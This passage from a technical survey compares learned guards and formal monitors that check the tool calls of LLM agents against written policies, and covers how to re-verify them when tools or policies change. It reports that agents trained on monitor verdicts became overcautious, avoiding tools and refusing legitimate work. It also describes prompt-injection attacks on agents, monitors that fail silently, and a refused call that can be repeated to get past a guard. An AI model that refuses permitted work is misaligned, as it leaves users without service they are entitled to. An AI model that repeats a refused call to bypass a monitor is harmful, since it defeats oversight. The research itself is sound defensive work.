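A new application may also record the same events in a different format. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to present 1,000 public safety cases in up to five forms: a user prompt, an assistant's response, a conversation, an agent's trace and a trace of several agents. They trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters to represent different forms of the same case similarly when the correct label was the same.

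They tested it on agent traces in an unfamiliar log format (ATBench) and on two benchmarks that supply policies it was not trained on (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B, a specialist in agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
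| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialist in policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The guard specialized for policy violations was the best on its own kind of input and nearly useless on ATBench. UniGuard never failed this badly, but a score in the sixties is modest, because a guard that flagged every case would score about 67 on a test set where half the cases are unsafe.

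Pham and colleagues also trained UniGuard to give more reliable confidence estimates, so that an operator could send doubtful cases to a person. They set the confidence threshold so that the guard should decide at least 80% of cases by itself. On the three new benchmarks it decided 73% to 78%, compared with 34% to 42% for a version without the confidence training. The version without this training had higher F1 scores on the cases it decided.

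These experiments change the format and the policy. Pham and colleagues list new content, such as an unfamiliar tool or kind of violation, as a separate problem, and they don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new domains, tools or policies. Adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set raised the score on that benchmark to 70.3 but barely changed the other two scores, which suggests that training on one set of policies helps mainly with similar ones.

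### A general model as verifier

PolicyGuide relies on a workflow graph in addition to the model's reading of the policy. For each domain, GPT 5.4 first converts the policy and tool list into a graph whose nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Kang and colleagues checked each graph against its policy by hand but did not edit it.

Before the agent answers each user message, a verifier model receives the conversation, the policy, the graph and a saved record of the customer's open requests. For each request, the verifier starts at the saved position and moves along the graph until it reaches a step whose requirements the conversation has not met. It then sends those requirements to the agent. The user's own messages can establish choices and consent, but a tool result must confirm facts about eligibility.

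The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed in all four runs. The middle column gives results for an earlier system by the same team, in which a model checks each database change only when the agent proposes it.

| Domain | No guard | Check at each change | PolicyGuide | Policy requirements that prescribe an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 4.7% |
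| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 3.6% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 54.0% |

The retail gain is not statistically significant. In telecom, the agent has to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the result, often without changing anything itself, so a check on the agent's changes runs too late or not at all. A formal monitor that checks only the agent's consequential calls would have the same problem.

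Kang and colleagues also gave the verifier the raw policy instead of the graph, which is their closest test of whether a model can simply read a new domain's rules. Success in all four runs fell from 62.0% to 52.0% in airline. On 40-task subsets of the other domains, it fell from 72.5% to 57.5% in retail, no better than having no guard, and from 67.5% to 35.0% in telecom. Much of the gain therefore comes from the graph, so someone must build and check a new graph for each domain instead of new formal bindings.

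*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that combines both approaches. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, while a model estimates probabilities for the answers to yes-or-no questions about the conversation. An offline compiler wrote 86 such questions for the six airline tools that change data. In one run of 50 airline tasks with a GPT-4.1 agent, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. One run is too little to show whether using both is better than using the code alone, but the result doesn't support replacing exact checks with a model where the facts are already in a database.

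### Training an agent with a monitor's verdicts

Yu, who also led the work on NOMOS, used its monitor to produce training data. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempted AgentDojo tasks several times while under attack, and the monitor then checked the recorded runs for violations. Yu used successful runs without violations as positive examples and violating runs, cut off right after the forbidden call, as negative examples. Yu then trained the agent to prefer the positive run over the negative one for the same task.

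The share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3% after training on tasks from the banking, travel and workspace suites, measured on other tasks from the same suites. When the negative examples were instead runs that had failed for another reason and contained no violation, the share was 31.9%, so the monitor's verdicts contributed information that ordinary failures did not.

For the transfer test, Yu trained the agent on banking and travel only and evaluated it on workspace.

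| Training | Workspace runs with a violation | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| Banking and travel | 16.7% | 0.6% | 42.9% |
| All three suites | 14.1% | 0.6% | 46.0% |

Training on only the other two suites achieved most of the reduction in violations seen when workspace was included in training. However, the improvement came mostly from the two tools that workspace shares with travel. Violations with send_email fell from 16.1% of runs to zero, and those with create_calendar_event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. Among tools found only in workspace, violations fell from 2.6% to zero for deleting emails but rose from 3.9% to 8.3% for deleting files.

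Yu suggests that the agent learned a norm common to the policies, which is not to act on a target the user didn't name. Workspace and travel also share the predicates that express this norm. Since one run in six still broke a rule, Yu claims that the agent's training transferred measurably, but not that it understands policies in general. That is a fair reading, because an agent that understood the norm should have applied it to files as well as emails. The transfer result comes from one training run, and the developers knew the workspace suite's attacks when they wrote the monitor's rules for it. Yu didn't test Slack, where the fixed NOMOS rules had blocked most legitimate work.

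Part of the gain came from the agent avoiding risky tools altogether. After training on all three suites, the agent made 2.2 permitted send_money calls per 100 banking runs, down from 24.4. In travel, it stopped creating calendar events, and utility fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. In the τ²-bench airline domain, a version of the method produced an agent that made no changes in 60 conversations. According to Yu, the agent needs to see a tool in both permitted and forbidden uses, or it may learn to avoid the tool instead of the violation. Seeing both isn't always enough, since the travel data included 25 legitimate calendar events.

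Errors in the monitor also affect the training data. The monitor marked 71 successful training runs as violations, but in 26 of them it had refused a legitimate change, so the agent was never trained on those 26 as good examples. An organisation that trains an agent on a badly adapted policy could build the policy's mistakes into the model, where they would be harder to find and correct than in a rule file.

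Yu keeps the monitor in place after training. Training reduced the share of runs in which the monitor intervened from 39.2% to 8.8%, so the agent was refused less often.

### Learned guards compared with formal rules

A formal monitor refuses every call that its rules forbid, given the facts it receives. A learned guard has only an error rate measured on past cases. Kang and colleagues state that PolicyGuide is not a guarantee and should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. PolicyGuide intercepts the first unauthorised change after a user message, but an agent that ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call can make the change. The gate in *Think Before You Act* lets a write call run unchecked after two revisions. Developers could make such refusals binding, but every mistaken refusal would then stop legitimate work. A formal guarantee can also be worthless. For example,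 the NOMOS rules in workspace with inactive bindings never refused a call.

In an unseen domain, formal rules and learned guards can both fail without an obvious sign. A rule's failure is easier to diagnose, because a developer can compare the rule with the tool's arguments and find what is missing. Developers can't inspect TS-Guard this way, so they have to label calls from the new domain and count its errors, and the error rate they measure may not hold against an attacker who studies the guard. A learned guard can, however, interpret a tool or a phrase that no rule mentions. The probabilistic verification described earlier could combine rules with a learned guard, with error rates remeasured in the new domain.

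Formal checks usually run much faster than model-based ones. AgentSpec's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, whereas TS-Guard took 1.36 seconds per check and GPT-4o took 1.98 seconds in Mou and colleagues' tests. PolicyGuide's verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation. A model that only returns probabilities for fixed answers costs far less, at under $0.002 per airline task in *Think Before You Act*. These figures are in different units and come from different hardware, and they exclude the work of preparing rules, graphs or training data.

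A formal rule gives the same verdict whichever model runs the agent, although a different model might have drafted a different rule. A learned guard's performance can depend heavily on the choice of model. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with another guard built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success stayed near 1%, but utility fell from 42.8% to 24.9%. Larger models are not reliably better. In *Think Before You Act*, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 80.7% of telecom tasks in all three runs with a 27-billion-parameter verifier and 97.4% with a 9-billion-parameter one. The telecom gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer. PolicyGuide's airline graph helped agents built on Claude and Gemini as well as GPT, but Kang and colleagues changed the verifier together with the agent, so the results can't separate the effect of changing one from the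 effect of changing the other.

Kang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into code that checks tool calls. On the same airline tasks, the same agent succeeded in 77.5% of runs with PolicyGuide, 57.5% with ToolGuard, and 64.0% with neither. ToolGuard did well on tasks where the agent should refuse, but it halved the success rate on tasks that required a change. This is evidence against only one set of compiled checks, because two other systems that use formal rules, NOMOS and FORGE, both raised average success on airline tasks.

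Most of the other results can't be ranked against each other, even when they use the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, Mou and colleagues count correctly classified calls and successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent, Yu counts runs in which Qwen3-8B broke a NOMOS rule, and the NOMOS experiments used a gemma agent with a different baseline attack success rate. UniGuard was scored on recorded cases, not live agents. A fair comparison would test a formal monitor and a learned guard with the same agent, attacks and written policy, in a domain that neither team had seen, and would report false refusals for both.

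## The cost of verifying again after a change

However a company checks its monitor, it does so against one set of tools and one version of the policy. If either changes after deployment, the company has to work out which earlier checks are still valid. Moving a policy to a new domain raises the same problem on a larger scale, because many things change at once.

### How often tools change

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a server list its tools and a host program call them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official registry of MCP servers for 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. About 19% of the entries had changed by the end, but Bharti treats this figure only as a trend because it rests on few groups of servers. The descriptions themselves changed more slowly, with 3.3% different after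 30 days. If all servers changed at the average daily rate, 73% of entries would have changed in 89 days instead of about 19%, so a minority of servers probably account for many of the changes.

Registry data can't reveal when a tool changes but its description stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the tools themselves in *ProbeID*. They installed exact versions of 16 published servers, sent fixed requests to 59 tools that only read data, and recorded the answers. Over the next eleven weeks, they repeated the requests eleven times. Their program ignores fields that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores the difference between two answers from 0 (identical) to 1. They counted a tool as changed only if its answers differed more than they had between repeated calls at the start.

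Seven of the 59 tools changed, although no server's recorded version did.

| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | The reported weather and air quality | Ordinary updates |
| One AWS documentation tool | Its recommendations, with a difference of 0.10 after a day and 1.00 after 55 days | The online service behind it |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The form of their error messages | A different version of a shared library, after a reinstall |

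Most of these changes would not affect a policy. The weather tools were working as intended, and the new error messages would matter only to a monitor that reads them, for instance to decide whether a payment failed. The 12% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often policies break. It also doesn't cover tools that send money or post messages.

Chen and colleagues excluded another tool because the cause of its change lay outside its server. Someone renamed a directory on the test machine, and the file server then listed a second directory that it was allowed to read. Despite the exclusion, this change would matter for a monitor that takes its list of permitted directories from the tool, because the list would have changed even though the server's software and launch command had not.

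### A valid call with a new effect

A tool can also change between the moment an agent proposes a call and the moment the call runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server, where two versions treat a missing argument differently:

```
call                                      version 1.4   version 1.3
create_repository(name)                   private       public
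create_repository(name, private: true)    private       private
```

Suppose an agent proposes the first call under version 1.4, and the operator rolls back to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval. The call is still valid and the approval is still on record, but the new repository is public. A monitor that checks only the arguments would not detect the change, because the arguments are the same.

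In the GitHub case, the tool's published description also changed, so comparing descriptions could have revealed the problem. But a tool's behavior can change when its description doesn't. Two versions of DBHub, a database server, had the same relevant description, but the older one changed a database in read-only mode and the newer one refused the same call. Kim and Kang also tested a hosted agent with a made-up tool whose default changed while calls awaited permission, and all 12 delayed calls had the new effect.

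The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool the agent saw when it formed the call. That version runs the call if it is still available. Once it has been retired, another version may run the call only if the host had approved that version as a successor when the agent formed the call. To approve a successor, a program reads the successor's source code using a profile that people have reviewed. It makes a cautious estimate of what the particular call could do and compares this with what the call was meant to do.

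Kim and Kang compared this method with simpler rules on six pending calls. Three of the calls would still create a private repository under the other version, and three would create a public one.

| Rule for pending calls | Private repositories created | Public repositories created |
|---|---|---|
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 | 0 |
| Run only the original version | 0 | 0 |
| Reject the other version for all calls | 0 | 0 |
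| Accept the other version for all calls | 3 | 3 |

Six calls are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate how often it would help. The method also needs the tool's source code, so it couldn't detect a change in a remote service such as the one behind the AWS documentation tool.

### What five kinds of change affect

For each of five changes, the next table applies the earlier conditions under which a proof carries over. "Tests" here include replays, live runs and simulated attacks. No experiment has checked the whole table, but parts of it rest on cases described below.

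| Change | Specification | Bindings | Assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Stands if its rules cover the tool's effects | Add the tool and look for rules that now apply | Check coverage and what the tool can alter | Add cases that use the tool |
| Renamed argument | Stands | Recheck every rule that reads the argument | Confirm that only the name changed | Repeat calls that the rules should refuse |
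| Changed effect | Stands if the policy's aim is the same | Recheck how the rules classify the tool | Correct the contract and redo proofs that use it | Repeat cases that use the tool |
| Amended policy clause | Recheck the clause and its interactions | Stand if the clause uses the same predicates | Stand if the clause relies on no new facts | Repeat cases that the clause affects |
| No user confirmation | Replace the confirmation rule | Bind the replacement | Recheck what counts as consent | Repeat attacks and legitimate tasks |

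The engine can stay the same in all five cases, unless a new rule needs something that its language can't express.

### A new tool

If the monitor blocks unknown tools, a new tool needs no immediate checks. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a commercial system that blocks unknown tools on Gmail's MCP server. The operator lists the permitted tools, such as searching mail and creating drafts. If the server later advertises a tool for deleting every message, the agent can't call it until the operator adds it to the list.

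When the company wants to use the new tool, someone has to decide which rules apply to it. They may also have to check the rules for other tools. Suppose a chat agent may message only people in the contact list, and the application adds a tool for creating contacts. An attacker could get the agent to add an outsider and then message them. The messaging rule and its binding haven't changed, but the rule depended on the agent being unable to edit the list.

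A new tool can also make a discarded rule necessary. NOMOS rejected the airline's authentication rule because the airline had no tool for identifying customers. If the airline added such a tool, the rule could work, but it would be missing from the saved rule file. Checking the saved rules would not reveal the omission, so the airline would have to compile the written policy again.

### A renamed argument

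If a payment tool's `recipient` argument becomes `recipients`, the policy still means the same thing, but a rule that reads the old name may stop working. The result depends on how the monitor treats missing arguments. According to Yu and colleagues, such a rule would permanently block the tool in their customer-service version of NOMOS, but would never block anything in the AgentDojo version. Users would soon report a blocked tool, but they might not notice a rule that had stopped blocking.

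NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks in milliseconds whenever it loads a rule file, but it checks argument names only when it compiles the policy. A company that updated a tool and reloaded its old rules could therefore miss a fault in the argument names.

The new name may also indicate a change in meaning. A plural argument probably accepts several recipients, and a rule that checks only the first would let the others through. After correcting the binding, the company should test one payment to an unknown account and another to both a known account and an unknown one. Old recordings can't replace these tests unless someone first converts their calls to use the new argument.

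### A changed effect

When a tool's effect changes, the tool contract may be wrong even though the rule and its binding look correct. Someone has to correct the contract and repeat any proof that relied on it. In Soteria, this work can stay fairly local because He and colleagues verify each standard procedure separately. If the cancellation tool changes, the company has to verify the cancellation procedure again. It doesn't have to reverify larger plans that use the procedure if the procedure's contract, including the facts it records for the policy check, stays the same.

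Discovering the change is the harder problem. ProbeID can do this for some tools by storing their responses to test requests and repeating a random selection of those requests before use. For a tool that changes data, ProbeID needs a resettable sandbox. In one such test, the genuine tool replaced a stored value as requested, while an altered copy left it unchanged. ProbeID distinguished them by reading the value back.

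A larger test replaced tools on four servers with altered versions that had the same names and descriptions. The agent then worked on 16 tasks.

| | Without ProbeID | With up to 512 requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that returned wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 | 9 |
| Tasks scored as successful | 16 | 16 |

The wrong values didn't affect the benchmark's success score, so a company that monitored only task success would have missed the change. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose stored requests never triggered the altered behaviour. One calculated determinants, but its stored requests referred to matrices that didn't exist, so both versions returned the same error. More requests of this kind wouldn't have helped. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that secretly copies data elsewhere while giving the usual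 answers.

A stricter rule can sometimes avoid depending on an effect that might change. For GitHub, the monitor could refuse any repository-creation call that doesn't explicitly set `private: true`, which has the same effect in both versions.

### An amended policy clause

If the tools stay the same and only the policy changes, the tool contracts can stand. The amount of rechecking then depends partly on whether the new policy permits anything that the old one forbade. *Progent* (2025) gives an exact definition, in which *P* is the old policy and *P′* the new one:

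```
A(P)        all tool calls that P allows
Narrowing   every call in A(P′) is also in A(P)
Widening    some call in A(P′) is not in A(P)
```

Progent expresses the comparison between the old and new policies as a logical formula, then uses a solver to check whether the new policy could allow any call that the old one doesn't. Restricting a Slack message to one named recipient narrows the policy, while adding a tool widens it.

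The solver is most useful when an amendment tightens one condition and loosens another. For example, a bank might let its agent send up to $500 to known accounts, then change the policy to allow up to $300 to any account. The limit is lower, but the new policy permits a $200 payment to an unknown account, which the old policy prohibited, so the change widens what the agent may do.

Narrowing, like removing a tool, preserves every proof that a given bad event never happens, as long as the other assumptions stay the same. Widening adds runs that the proof may not cover, so someone has to repeat the proof.

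Even a change that only narrows a policy can stop an agent from working, such as by blocking a lookup that another rule requires, so checks that tasks can still be completed need repeating. Proofs that a particular plan follows the policy also need repeating. For example, a Soteria plan that refunds $400 may have obeyed the old rules but would break a new $300 limit.

Progent's comparison applies to rules about a tool's name and arguments. For rules that depend on history, such as one that requires prior approval, the comparison would have to hold at every point in every possible trace. The solver also can't determine whether the new rule matches the amended clause. If the amendment lowers a limit to $300, the solver will report a widening if someone enters $3,000 by mistake, but it will report the expected narrowing if someone enters $30, so that mistake could go unnoticed.

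A person therefore still has to read the new rule. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce how much code that person has to read. In one version, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, programs that check an agent's work against it, and proofs that these programs match the specification. Lean checks the proofs, so people need to review only the specification. This helps when a clause is amended, but the guarantee assumes that the system extracts the right facts from the agent's work. A language model extracts any facts that aren't in structured tool data. If a tool's output changes, someone has to test the extraction again.

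### The loss of user confirmation

Suppose a company moves an agent from live customer service to overnight processing, where no user is available. A rule that requires a user to confirm each change beforehand would block every change, although its safety proof would still hold.

When Yu and colleagues revised their policy for AgentDojo's bank to accept a request in place of a confirmation, only one of the three compiled rules changed. They also removed a reference to later agreement from the policy text about recipients, but the rules about recipients and passwords kept their predicates and tools.

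This small edit to the rule file weakens protection more than its size suggests, because a request is weaker evidence than a confirmation. The user may ask for a payment without seeing the final amount or account. NOMOS also checks requests loosely, which is how the agent sent money to known payees when the user hadn't asked for those payments. The company would have to decide whether to accept this risk, then repeat the attack tests and the tests of legitimate work. It could also collect approvals before the overnight run, but it would need a trustworthy record of what each user approved.

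### Replay before deployment

After changing its rules, a company can replay old runs to check whether the new rules would refuse legitimate work. NOMOS checks each pair of rule and tool separately and flags a pair if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to that tool in successful runs.

The telecom rule that had reversed the policy on overdue bills exceeded this threshold, since it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Those requests occurred in about half of the successful runs. The rule caused no such trouble for the tool that restores a phone line, so the right repair was to remove it only from the payment request tool.

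The threshold is below 100% because even this seriously wrong rule allowed two calls. With a threshold of 100%, NOMOS might have caught the fault in a small set of recordings and then missed it when more were added. The confirmation rule on airline bookings had the highest rate of the final airline and retail rules, at 83.3%, so NOMOS flagged none of them.

Replaying legitimate runs detects only rules that block too much. A payment rule that reads a missing argument may refuse nothing, and its 0% refusal rate on those runs looks ideal. To find that fault, a company needs recorded or hand-written examples of calls that the rule should refuse.

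Recordings also go out of date. They contain no calls to a new tool, and they show the old effects of a tool that has since changed. Even without a change, one of the 40 combinations in the airline and retail rules had no relevant call in a successful run, so replay could not check it. A company that moves its agent from a bank to a team chat has to collect new recordings first. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an unguarded airline run took about 20 seconds, so their 250 runs would take roughly 84 minutes one after another. Preparing realistic tasks and a simulated workplace would probably take much longer.

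### What researchers have measured

The available figures measure different kinds of work, and most describe the first preparation of a system.

| System | Machine work | Human work | First preparation or later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline rules | 40 model calls, with no API charge on a local model or $1.02 on a hosted one | Prepare the predicates and tables | First preparation |
| Soteria, three benchmarks | A model drafts the formulas | A few hours per benchmark | First preparation |
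| interwhen, Lean version | A model writes the specification, programs and proofs | Review the specification | First preparation |
| ProbeID, four servers | 152,348 tool calls to record and calibrate the reference answers | Decide whether the original tools are trustworthy | First preparation |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | Analyse 32 software releases | Examine three releases that the profiles couldn't handle | Later changes |

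The $1.02 for NOMOS covers only the hosted model's calls, not the human preparation that comes first, and Yu and colleagues don't report how long that preparation takes. The agent succeeded in 46.4% of airline runs with the hosted model's rules, 47.6% with the local model's rules, and 42.8% with 16 rules written by hand. Drafting rules with a small local model may therefore be good enough, at least for this airline.

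Recompiling an amended policy would presumably take about as many model calls as compiling the original, but a person would also have to compare the new rules with the old ones. The model's output varies even for the same policy, which is why two extractions from one airline policy led to ten rules in one case and eight in the other. Recompiling after a small amendment could therefore change unrelated rules. A comparison like Progent's could help find such changes if someone extended it to rules that depend on history.

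He et al. spent a few hours on each of three benchmarks, which had 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They had designed the language themselves and worked with short, public policies. A company's staff might need much longer for a policy that spans several documents and whose writers disagree about what it means. But the company would do this work once per domain, not for each request.

Bhat and colleagues likewise argue that a company can spread the cost of building its checking programs over many later runs. That is reasonable when the policy is stable. If the policy or the tools change every week, the company spreads the cost over fewer runs, and its staff have to keep reviewing new specifications.

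Using a model to verify each call avoids some preparation but adds work to every run. Yu and colleagues built a version of such a verifier and compared it with NOMOS on the airline tasks. The verifier made 347 model calls in 250 runs and increased the average running time by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. NOMOS made no model calls during the runs. The two didn't differ significantly in task success.

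ProbeID also requires ongoing testing and maintenance. In its less demanding setting, which allows up to 32 test requests per check, it made 8,412 test requests while the agent made 1,180 ordinary calls, or about seven per call. Chen and colleagues chose this setting after seeing earlier results. When ProbeID refuses a tool after a legitimate update, someone has to examine the update and record new reference answers.

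No published study appears to have measured how many hours people need to re-verify an agent's policy after a change of tools or domain. The closest is by Kim and Kang, who wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 official software releases. Nobody had to change a profile for 29 of the releases, and the other three needed human attention. This suggests that most updates to a familiar tool may need little human work. But the count doesn't include the time spent writing the profiles or examining the three exceptions, and each profile covers only certain arguments and effects. A move from banking to team chat is a much larger change, because the new tools may have no profiles.

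### A comparison with verified software

Developers of verified software have recorded how much work it takes to repeat proofs after a change, though not for agent policies. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes changes to an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's hardware. The developers had already proved that the kernel's code matched its specification. Adding a function that combined several existing operations took a day to design and build, and less than a week of one person's time to re-verify.

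Another change affected less than 5% of the kernel's code but took about a year of one person's work to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The amount of changed code was a poor guide to the effort because the change introduced a new kind of temporary access right, which broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

These times can't be applied to agent monitors, which are usually much smaller than a kernel and whose proofs language models can now write. The difference between the two changes may still be relevant. Adding a tool that only combines operations the monitor already handles resembles the first change. Removing user confirmation, even with a one-sentence edit to the policy, could resemble the second if many rules treat confirmation as evidence of consent.
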